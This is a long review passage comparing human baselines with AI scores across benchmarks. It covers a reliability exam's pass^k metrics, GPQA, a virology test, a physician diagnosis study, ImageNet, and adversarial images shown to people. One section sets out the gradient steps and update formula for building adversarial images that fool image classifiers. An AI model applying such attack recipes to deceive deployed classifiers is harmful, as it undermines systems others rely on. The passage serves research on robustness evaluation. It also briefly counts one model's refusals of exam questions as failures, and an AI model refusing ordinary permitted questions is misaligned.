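Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across the 19 skills that had at least five candidate seeds. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Models tended to be less accurate on the skills where people were more accurate.

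People were most accurate on questions about pictures (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%). Models scored 83% on picture questions and 98% on mathematical ones. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. More reasoning before answering helped little with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose 42 points on mathematical questions but only three on picture questions.

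The authors warn that this analysis can be used to compare only the orderings, not absolute accuracy. The human figures cover all 315 candidate seeds, while the model figures cover the 136 that survived, and the authors wrote every seed to make models fail.

The way they wrote the seeds might also explain some of the negative correlation. If models are already very good at logical deduction, a writer may need a tricky question to make one fail, and people may struggle with it too. But a writer who wants a model to miscount can use a picture that most people find easy. The five models on the first panel showed the same ordering across all 315 candidates, so the later cuts didn't create it, but all of them had already passed the failure filter.

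### Requiring 16 correct answers

The exam's main score measures consistency and is based on pass^k, the chance that k rollouts are all correct. The authors ran each model six times on every question. Besides pass^4, they report pass@4, the chance that at least one of four rollouts is correct.

To estimate these two figures, the authors imagine drawing four of the six rollouts at random. If c of the six were correct, then

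pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4) and pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a pass@1 of 83% and a pass@4 of 100%. Its pass^4 is only 33%, because just five of the 15 possible draws avoid the wrong answer.

Family pass^4 extends this to a seed and its three variants. It is the product of their four pass^4 values and estimates the chance that a model answers all four questions correctly four times each. A model that answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth in five of six attempts scores 33% for the family.

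The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on pass@1 (91.2%) but 29.4 points behind on family pass^4 (63.0%). The lowest family pass^4 among the 18 models was 18.6%.

Refusals count as failures, and even rare ones can matter because a family's record is no longer perfect after one failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of rollouts. If those refusals and a few answers that ran over the length limit had counted as correct, its family pass^4 would have been 67.4%. The graders also differed, with a human reviewer marking the people's answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro marking the models'.

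### What people would score under the same rule

Each person answered a seed once, so there is no human family pass^4. Estimating one from the human accuracy of 90.8% would require assuming that all 16 answers are independent. Under that assumption, the chance of getting them all right would be 0.908^16, or about 21%, far below the best model's score.

But the same calculation fails for GPT-6.2 Astra. It gives 0.978^16, or about 70%, while the measured figure is 92.4%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the model's errors cluster on particular questions. Its pass@4 of 97.9% and pass^4 of 97.5% are almost the same, so it gets nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. It seems to have failed about 11 of the 544 questions on nearly every try and rarely missed the rest.

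The answer for people depends on how their errors cluster:

| Assumption | People | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 answers are independent | 21% | 70% |
| Repeats of a question always agree, but the four questions are independent | 68% | 91% |
| All 16 answers are right or all are wrong | 91% | 98% |
| Measured result | None | 92.4% |

The second assumption nearly holds for GPT-6.2 Astra. Across the 12 best models, failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing the others. People may behave differently. Someone who miscounts a cluster of keys through inattention might well count them correctly the next time, whereas someone who misunderstands a rule could get all four questions wrong.

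As in the car wash survey, differences between people matter here. If half of them were right 99% of the time and the other half 82.6% of the time, their average would still be 90.8%. But their average chance of 16 correct answers would be about 45%, not 21%, even if each person's errors were independent.

A human score of 91% would be just behind the best of the 18 models, and a score of 21% just ahead of the worst. The published data can't narrow that range much, so the human figure has to be measured. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run repeated trials with people. Asking someone the same question four times would be awkward because people remember their answers, but asking the same person each of the four questions in a family once would be much easier. Kelly and colleagues define a matching measure for models, family pass^1, which requires one correct answer to each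 question in the family.

That would also provide the first human answers to the variants, which make up three quarters of the test. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but there were few failures on the other three questions. The variant had passed the audit, so it may well expose a weakness that the models share. Without human answers, though, it is hard to rule out that the question would mislead people too.

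### Comparing single answers

Pass@1 is a closer match to what people did, since it measures one attempt at one question. Twelve of the 18 models had a pass@1 above 90.8%. Those scores include the variants, which only the models answered. Based on the published figures, the 18 models averaged about 90% on the 136 final seeds alone, almost the same as people.

Selection still affects both figures. The seeds had made older models fail, which probably lowers the models' average, while reusing the human ratings raises the human average. If new raters scored 85%, as roughly estimated, people would do worse than the average model in the ranking. These results give little support to the idea that people reliably get such questions right while leading models don't. They also don't show that models are better at everyday tasks in general, because the questions weren't a random sample of those tasks.

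The models did no better on the seeds that people found easiest. Their average pass@1 was 89% on the 86 seeds that all four people solved, compared with 93% on the seeds that three people solved. So the models' failures aren't just a result of including questions that some people find hard. But the 86 seeds were selected for their perfect human scores, some of which may have been due to luck, so those scores can't establish how people would do on a second try.

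Small human samples also make comparisons between people and models less reliable on similar tests. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 questions, including trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. SimpleBench once claimed that people outperformed every model tested, the best of which had scored 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out. A gap of 1.8 points was not strong evidence of a human lead with only nine people in the sample.

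### The case for testing easy tasks

Kelly and colleagues' main argument for the exam is that developers should measure and raise the "reliability floor", the level of performance that a model reaches every time. This argument doesn't depend on how people score. Most benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a difficult problem once, or at least once in several attempts. But in automated work, there may be nobody to pick the right answer out of four attempts. Users also can't be sure what to trust a model with if it solves one question and fails a nearly identical one.

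This is a good reason to report pass^4 alongside pass@1. Two models with similar average accuracy can differ in whether their errors are scattered or confined to a few questions. If a model always fails the same questions, a company might be able to find them in advance and send that work elsewhere. Scattered errors are harder to plan around, though running the model several times and taking the most common answer can remove many of them.

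The authors conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, because almost every family had at least one correct answer among its 16. That standard is generous, since a model can meet it by solving the seed and failing all three variants every time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this measure even though it almost always failed about 11 questions. On those questions, the model is better described as unable than as inconsistent. Across all the models, the authors attribute roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 to questions that a model failed on all six tries.

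Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks as its errors accumulate. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing without an error falls below half after 35 steps, if the steps are independent and nobody corrects a mistake. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for the steps of a task than for repeats of one question, since the steps usually differ. But the 98% comes from questions chosen to expose weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the exam is not a uniform sample of everyday queries, so the error rate per step in ordinary work could be quite different.

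Google DeepMind is running a public contest until 15 December 2026 for everyday questions that today's models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise as prizes. Rojas reports that winning entries should help shape future versions of the exam. Today's models would then face questions chosen because these models had got them wrong, so their scores could fall even if the models had not changed.

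## Science, virology and diagnosis tests: experts or laypeople as the human baseline

The questions in Humanity's First Exam need no special training, so almost any careful adult could serve as the human baseline. For tests of specialist knowledge, researchers have to choose whose score to use, because a virologist and a schoolteacher will score very differently on a question about growing viruses. They also have to decide how much time to allow and whether participants may look things up or ask a colleague. These choices can change the human score enough to determine whether people or AI systems do better.

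### One annotator's 5.1%

An early and much quoted human baseline comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compares two people with GoogLeNet, the network that won that year's contest. Each could pick five categories per photograph, and was right if the official one was among them. The first person practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same photographs wrong. The second person practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

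Much of the difficulty came from the list of categories, which included more than 120 dog breeds. About 37% of the first person's errors involved fine distinctions between breeds or species, and another 24% came from not realising that a category existed. The 5.1% error rate therefore depends heavily on how well one person had learned the list.

Five months later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a network with an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result to beat the human figure. The paper adds that this doesn't make machine vision better than human vision in general. The lead was 0.16 percentage points, well within the human figure's sampling error of about 1.1 points either way. The answer key has problems too. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs and found about 12% of the original labels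 incorrect. The two people labelled different photographs, but a key of that quality can hardly settle a difference of 0.16 points.

### GPQA: scientists inside and outside their field

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a 2023 test of biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers hired PhD-level contractors, with incentives, to write questions that nobody could answer just by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a set of 448 four-option questions. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average.

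Guessing would score 25%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The outsiders aren't laypeople in the usual sense, and most adults would presumably score little above 25%.

The experts' score also depends on what counts as a mistake. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of tests on which AI has outperformed experts, reports that the score rises to 74% after discounting errors that the experts recognised in retrospect. That adjustment favours people unless the errors that models recognise on review are discounted too.

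Most published model scores cover only GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both of the experts who checked it were right and most of the outsiders were wrong. Those answers can't also serve as a fair baseline for the subset, because selecting questions this way raises the experts' score and lowers the outsiders'. The scores of 65% for experts and 34% for outsiders come from the wider test, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks model scores, attributes them to the 198 questions.

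OpenAI avoided this problem in 2024 by recruiting its own PhD holders to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a report in *Nature* quoted by Human Progress. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the o1 model scored 77.3% overall, with 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI gives no human scores by subject, so we can't tell from these figures whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry.

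A blog post, *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), objects that passing the experts' 70% isn't superhuman, because nobody expects a biologist to do well on physics questions. If each subject supplied a third of the questions and experts got everything in their own field right, 70% would mean that they scored only about 55% outside it. But this assumes that each expert answered questions in all three subjects, which OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement. If they answered only questions in their own subjects, 70% is a specialist score and the objection fails. The split into thirds is also wrong, since OpenAI's scores by subject imply that biology supplies only about a tenth of the questions. The post argues more convincingly that three specialists working together might answer nearly everything, in which case the test couldn't show that a model is better than such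 a group.

The best score listed by Artificial Analysis is GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. Vals AI, which publishes another public ranking, *GPQA Diamond*, no longer tests new models on the questions because the scores no longer distinguish them. A model at this level beats the human baseline whether that is 34%, 65% or 74%. The choice of baseline mattered more for GPT-4o, which scored 50.6% in OpenAI's 2024 test, well above the outsiders and well below the experts.

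### Virologists answering questions in their own areas

Human participants had better conditions in the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, and 57 virologists helped develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. For the baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their own specialities and could use the internet. eWeek reports that they averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of them.

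The virologists benefited from web access and from questions matched to their specialities, whereas the model had to answer questions from every speciality. Working alone for a short time would put them at a disadvantage. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which uses biology benchmarks with a similar answer format, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. A virologist whose cell cultures keep dying would normally have days to think and colleagues to ask. If the virologists in the 2025 test worked under similar limits, 22.1% understates what they could do in their own laboratories.

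The scoring helps explain why specialists did so badly on their own subject. In the recommended version of the test, an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who judges each of seven statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, gets the question right only 21% of the time.

Models also do worse under this rule. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare two sets of results for o3 and its predecessor o1. Both models scored 59% when they had to choose a single answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to find all the correct ones. The first set of results also used a slightly different selection of questions. Comparing o3's 59% with the virologists' 22.1% would overstate its lead by 15 points.

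More recent models do better still on this kind of test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks Beam among the strongest models on the virology test. On a related test about human pathogens, 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, against a human reference of 31%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that worked on the virology test, describes that reference as higher than the median score of experts who answered questions from their own areas. The models' lead over the median expert is therefore somewhat larger than their lead over the 31% reference, at least if the tailored questions were as hard as the full set.

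### Physicians without search engines or colleagues

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, put its doctors in a much weaker position. The study turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. Each starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with the full case file supplies the findings. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it on a five-point scale, where four or more counts as correct.

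The 21 physicians came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They each worked through an average of 36 cases, drawn from the 56 most recent, and got 19.9% right. The best physician got 41%. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% on its own. Microsoft's system, which has one model play a panel of five doctors, scored between 80% and 85.5% depending on the settings.

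Several conditions tilted the result against the physicians:

- The journal chooses its cases for difficulty and teaching value, and a generalist would send many of these patients to a specialist.
- The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other outside source.
- They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent 11.8 minutes on each.
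- To reach 85.5%, Microsoft's system ran several simulated panels and combined their conclusions, whereas each physician worked alone.

The ban on searching made sense because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. But it also kept physicians from consulting reference books, while the model could still draw on the large amount of medical literature it had absorbed in training. A fairer comparison might give physicians an offline medical library that leaves out the journal's cases.

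Other differences matter less. The headline AI scores cover all 304 cases, but the systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 that the physicians saw, most of which were published after the models were trained. Harsh marking didn't lower the physicians' scores much either, since doctors who rechecked 112 of the automatic marks disagreed with five.

Fortune (2025) quotes Microsoft's claim that its system's clinical reasoning exceeds, in many respects, that of "any individual physician". The study can't support that claim because it included no specialists. The top physician score of 41% is also a poor estimate of the best a generalist can do, because each physician had only 36 cases and scores would vary by chance. If all 21 physicians had been equally good, the luckiest would still have scored about 33%, and testing more physicians would tend to raise the top score.

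The results show that a generalist working alone and from memory solves far fewer of these cases than the AI systems do. Nori and colleagues see the most promise for clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places, who are more likely to work this way. But every patient in the test had a serious or unusual condition, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person.

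Margondai and colleagues still cited the figures of 80% to 85.5% in July 2026, but discounted them because of the test conditions and because Microsoft was testing its own product. They gave more weight to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, where Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned an officially certified 35 out of 42 points on new problems within the contestants' time limit.

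### Whose score should count

Nori and colleagues ask whether to compare AI with individual physicians or with hospital teams of generalists and specialists. The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

| Human standard | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Average person | Does the system lack an ability that most people have? |
| Worker who would otherwise do the job | Would using the system improve the results? |
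| Specialist | Can the system supply knowledge that few people have? |
| Best human | Can the system do what no individual can? |
| Expert panel | Could the system replace a whole team? |

In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* (2023), the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen argues for the second standard, which asks whether an AI's results beat the average of the people who normally perform the task. For medical scans, this means the average radiologist, not the average member of the public. Nielsen adds that in a remote village, there may be no one available to perform the task.

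This is a sensible starting point for deciding whether to use a system, but Nielsen also says that average outcomes matter and outliers don't. Two radiologists with the same average can differ in how often they miss a fatal tumour, and a hospital would want to know that before choosing between them.

OpenAI's GDPval test comes close to Nielsen's standard. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, and graders compared the answers of models and professionals without knowing which was which. Margondai and colleagues report that the best 2025 model did at least as well as the professional on just under half the tasks. GDPval's standard is probably a little stricter than Nielsen's, since experienced professionals may be better than the people an employer could hire.

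Reed and colleagues prefer specialists as the human baseline for tests of dangerous knowledge. They argue that a score below the expert level can help rule out a risk, because a model that knows less than a virologist is a poor substitute for one. A score above that level is weaker evidence that the risk exists, because a model that beats virologists on a written test may or may not enable a beginner to do the laboratory work. Finding out requires a study that compares beginners with and without the model's help.

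A group of people can score much higher than the average person. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule. Margondai and colleagues note that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, but that essentially every puzzle was solved by at least one person. The human baseline could therefore be 62% or nearly 100%. A model that scored 80% would do better than a typical person but worse than people collectively.

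In a real example from ImageNet, two annotators labelled the same 204 photographs. The less practised one got 24 wrong, the more practised one got 11 wrong, and GoogLeNet got 10 wrong. The network clearly beat one person and was level with the other. But both people were wrong on only five photographs, so the network made twice as many errors as the pair would if a correct answer from either person counted.

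However, the pair's score overstates how well they would do together, because it credits them whenever either was right, and only someone with the answer key could know which of them to believe. They also had up to ten guesses between them, while the network had five. Scoring them this way is the human equivalent of pass@k, which needs only one correct attempt. A real panel has to settle on one answer, and its members will sometimes talk each other out of the right one.

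### Changing the conditions but not the people

Human scores can shift a good deal even when the same people take the test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with 960 questions about pictures, taken from ten existing benchmarks and cut down to two options each. Participants saw some pictures for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as they liked. They read the question either before and after the picture, or only after it.

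People were 66.9% accurate when they glimpsed the picture without knowing the question, and 81.0% accurate when they knew the question and had unlimited time. Thirteen of 20 models beat the first figure, but only six beat the second. On one of the ten benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst conditions was 24 points.

The way images are displayed can also affect human scores. On V\*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants scored 60.6% at best, when guessing would have scored 50%. They saw the images at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to make out. Kang and colleagues don't fault the original figure, which was meant to show that people could solve the task.

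They recommend showing people the question first, letting them look for as long as they want, and using the same items, options and scoring as for the models. Where fine detail matters, people should be able to zoom in. If they can't, researchers should report that the display limited their score. They warn that even with these steps, the result isn't an upper limit on human ability.

Allowing more time per task can reverse the result of a comparison. Margondai and colleagues cite results from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Newer agents would do better, but the time limit still has to suit the work being compared.

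### What researchers disclose

Readers can allow for such conditions only if they know about them. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Forty-nine report a human baseline, and 28 of those don't give the number of participants. Only one paper states a time limit, and only one gives the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies themselves may have been done carefully, but readers usually can't tell how long people had to answer.

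Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found similar problems across a wider range of tests. They wrote a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, and used it to assess 115 baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models. They conclude that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI robustly, though developers often use them to claim "super-human" performance. They recommend more rigour at all three stages, so that baselines support meaningful comparisons and others can judge how far to trust them.

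A more specific set of rules exists for tests of chemical and biological risk. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and produced a reporting standard for AI developers. A developer that uses a human baseline should report:

- who the people were and how the researchers recruited them;
- their scores, and any differences between their test and the AI's; and
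- how the researchers elicited their performance.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer and explain another comparison. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting. Microsoft's study could do well on the first three items because it describes its physicians and their restrictions in some detail, even though they were generalists working from memory.

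Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three developers' reports from spring 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the virologists' score, while Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests, Gemini scored higher on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the virologists had taken the harder version of their test, in which they had to find every correct answer, and Gemini had taken the single-choice version. Reed and colleagues disclose this in a note under the chart, as STREAM requires, but the two scores still can't show how far apart Gemini and the virologists would be on the same test.

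## Adversarial images: attacks designed on networks and shown to people

Several of the tests described so far kept questions that models had happened to fail, but with images, a program can construct the failure. An adversarial image is an image altered on purpose to make a classifier mislabel it. It usually starts as an ordinary photograph, and a limit on how much each pixel may change keeps the alteration small. In a well-known example, a network that had correctly labelled a panda called it a gibbon after such a change, though people still see a panda.

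Adversarial images became a standard example of how fragile machine vision is compared with human vision. But the program that makes them searches for weaknesses in the network, and nobody can run the same search on a person.

### How gradients find an adversarial image

An image classifier turns a picture into a probability for each label it knows. Making one pixel slightly redder changes those probabilities slightly. The gradient is the list of all such effects, one for each pixel value, and anyone who has the network's parameters can calculate it. To make a photograph of bananas come out as "crocodile", an attacker:

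1. calculates how each pixel value affects the probability of "crocodile";
2. moves every value a small step in the direction that raises that probability;
3. pulls back any value that has moved further than a set limit, ε, from the original; and
4. repeats the process on the altered image.

If x is the original image and δ is the change so far, each round replaces δ with

clip(δ + α · sign(∇ log P(crocodile | x + δ)), −ε, ε),

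where ∇ stands for the gradient, α is the step size and "clip" enforces the limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2 means that no value may change by more than 2. Each change is tiny, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the search pushes nearly all of them in a helpful direction.

Researchers can't design adversarial images directly on people. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) points out that human answers vary from one showing to the next, depend on what came before, and provide no gradient. Researchers therefore design the images on networks and show them to people. They have some reason to expect the images to fool people too, because an image designed to fool one network often fools others, and an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth.

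The people in these experiments see images that researchers designed to fool networks. The fair comparison is therefore with a network that the researchers, likewise, did not use when they designed the images.

### Brief and unlimited viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, ran the brief-viewing experiment that Firestone cited. They used ten networks to design images, which they showed to 38 people. Each image appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. Participants pressed a button to choose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The alterations were limited to ε = 32, which is large enough for people to notice.

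An alteration of that size might just make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped alteration has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks that were not used to design the alterations, the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

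Most people were also less accurate with upright alterations than with flipped ones: 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for vegetables, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes. In another condition, neither label was right. People might have to choose between cat and dog for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In all three groups, they chose the attack's target label more often than chance would predict.

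Wichmann and Geirhos accept that people responded to the alterations, but object to calling this human vulnerability. The flashes were so short that people's baseline accuracy was only about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The labels were also closely related. This design is good for detecting a small effect, but it can't show that people would mistake a banana for a crocodile.

With unlimited time, people generally gave the original label. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People may really be more robust when they can look for longer, perhaps because the brain sends signals back to earlier stages of vision and these networks didn't. Or people may still be highly vulnerable, but to images that researchers can't find using such networks. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

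Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, examined longer viewing in more detail. In their first experiment, which used brief viewing, they found that errors were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped control. The participant numbers match those of the 2018 study in total and in all three groups, so this is probably the same data and not a replication.

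They then gave about 50 other people as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs. These people got 13.5% wrong with the upright alteration and 8.9% with the flipped one. The effect remained, but the researchers concede that an alteration this large may have hidden useful details.

Their main experiments avoided that problem by using smaller alterations, with ε between 2 and 16. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, one version had the alteration and the other had the same alteration flipped left to right. In another, the researchers altered one version towards "sheep" and the other towards "chair", and asked about sheep in some blocks and chairs in others. If people had just preferred the less damaged picture, the question wouldn't have affected their choice.

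Nearly 400 people took part in each of these two experiments. On average, they were about six percentage points more likely than chance to choose the version that the networks favoured. If new participants showed no such preference in a rerun, that would refute the finding.

With ε = 2, people followed the alteration on 52% of trials, and a network left out of the design followed it on 85.3%. Both faced an attack designed on other networks, so this is a much better match than comparing people with a network attacked directly. It still favours people somewhat, because the test network was more like the networks used in the design than a brain is. But that similarity alone is unlikely to explain why the network scored 35 points above chance and people only 2.

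The effect on people is also a slight preference when they answer an odd question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. People made few errors when they classified a single altered picture, even with ε = 16.

### Predicting the network's label

Another line of research used "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as an object. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 of these images, each with the network's label and a random alternative, and asked which label the network had chosen. People were right 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When all 48 labels were on the screen at once, 88% of people still did better than chance.

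That last figure counts people who beat chance, however narrowly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that matching the network on two of the 48 images was enough to be counted. Half of the people who matched it on only one image were counted too. By this method, people choosing at random would show about 45% agreement. On average, people matched the network on 10% of the images, which is better than the 2% expected from guessing, but none of the 335 people in two versions of the experiment matched it on even half.

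Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour and rough shape. One image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network called a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to pick if the other options are random objects, but harder if they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Across ten such images, people chose the network's label from four options 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they looked similar. Chance was 25% in both cases. The network had been more than 99% confident when choosing from 1,000 labels.

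The researchers picked those alternatives by eye because they were tempting, so 28.5% is a low estimate, like a model's score on questions chosen to make it fail. The choice of images also mattered, since for the same ten labels people scored well above chance on the images that best resembled the object and below chance on those that resembled it least.

Two further experiments provide stronger evidence. Dujmović and colleagues generated new images that looked like television static, and people matched them to the network's labels no better than chance. The team also collected images on which ten networks largely agreed, with any two giving the same label more than 90% of the time. A network and a person agreed about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were tempting.

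People can decipher some adversarial images, but these results refute the claim that they can do so in general. That claim would need evidence that people agree with the network on newly generated images, even when the alternative labels are plausible. Neither side measured how easily an attack can fool people. A fooling image contains no real object, so it has no correct label, and Wichmann and Geirhos note that predicting a machine's mistake is very different from making it.

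### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos turned the disagreement into a testable claim. They showed that changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 on the scale from 0 to 255, could make a standard network label the picture a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. They conjecture that no change this small would make people see a crocodile. They argue that people rely heavily on an object's shape, which tiny changes can't alter much.

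They also describe an experiment that would prove them wrong. People would look straight at the altered picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". They don't say how many would have to choose "crocodile". Since a few people will press the wrong button, a convincing result would need most viewers to choose "crocodile" for the altered picture and hardly any to choose it for the original photograph.

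The evidence so far favours the conjecture. The smallest alterations Veerabadran and colleagues used, which fall within the 1% limit, shifted people's choices by only two percentage points. But failed attempts can't prove that no such image exists, and Wichmann and Geirhos say that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

How an adversarial image affects people also depends on the networks used to design it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained to resist adversarial images. Small image changes designed on these networks strongly disrupted what people saw, or shifted it to a category the researchers had chosen. Extra viewing time did not always help.

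This shows that people had looked more robust partly because earlier researchers designed their images on less suitable networks. It doesn't refute the crocodile conjecture, because the limit applied to the total change across the image, so some pixels could change by more than 1%.

### Is 100% the right target?

If people misread some adversarial images too, it may be unreasonable to expect a network to get them all right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Their best network got 93.7% of the test pictures right without an attack and 73.7%, then a record, under attack with ε = 8. From many smaller training runs, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, no matter how much computing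 power anyone used.

To find out why, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled the network. On average, people recognised about 64% of them. Assuming they would have got all the other pictures right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers classified 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and nobody gave it with high confidence. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A network that labeled pictures exactly as people do would therefore score below 100% on this test, so 100% is the wrong target.

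The exact ceiling is less certain, because there were only three raters and they belonged to the team whose prediction they were checking. The claim would be in doubt if independent raters could recognise the original object in most of the 727 pictures, or if a network scored well above 90% against an equally strong attack.

The scores of 73.7% and 90.5% also don't measure how much more robust people are. The attack was designed to exploit the network's weaknesses, and people saw only the resulting images. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their human figures don't represent how people would do on images designed to fool people.

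Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. Elsayed and colleagues count it as an error when a person gives an altered picture a different label from the one people gave the original. Bartoldson and colleagues hold that if people no longer see a horse, the label "horse" is no longer valid. Under a strict version of that rule, nobody could fool a person, because we would attribute every apparent mistake to a change in the picture. Wichmann and Geirhos largely avoid the problem by limiting the change to 1%, which is unlikely to turn a picture of a banana into a picture of a crocodile.

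Their conjecture is compatible with the CIFAR-10 result. The CIFAR-10 attack allowed changes about three times as large, on much smaller pictures, and didn't have to produce a particular wrong label.

### Searches for disagreement in 2026

More recent studies have searched for other kinds of difference between people and networks. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four networks trained to resist attacks and looked for images on which two of them disagreed. In each round, a program tried 22 images from an image generator and used the results, rather than gradients, to choose the next 22. Each search could run for up to 500 rounds, or 11,000 images. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels for the 1,008 selected images, with no time limit.

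Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed against it. The average had to be 50%, because the two networks in each comparison always gave opposite answers and a person could agree with only one. The individual rates could have differed, but none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others. The same four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed against other networks.

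Seventeen other networks that were not involved in the search agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14 percentage points. This comparison is much fairer because the search had targeted neither these networks nor people.

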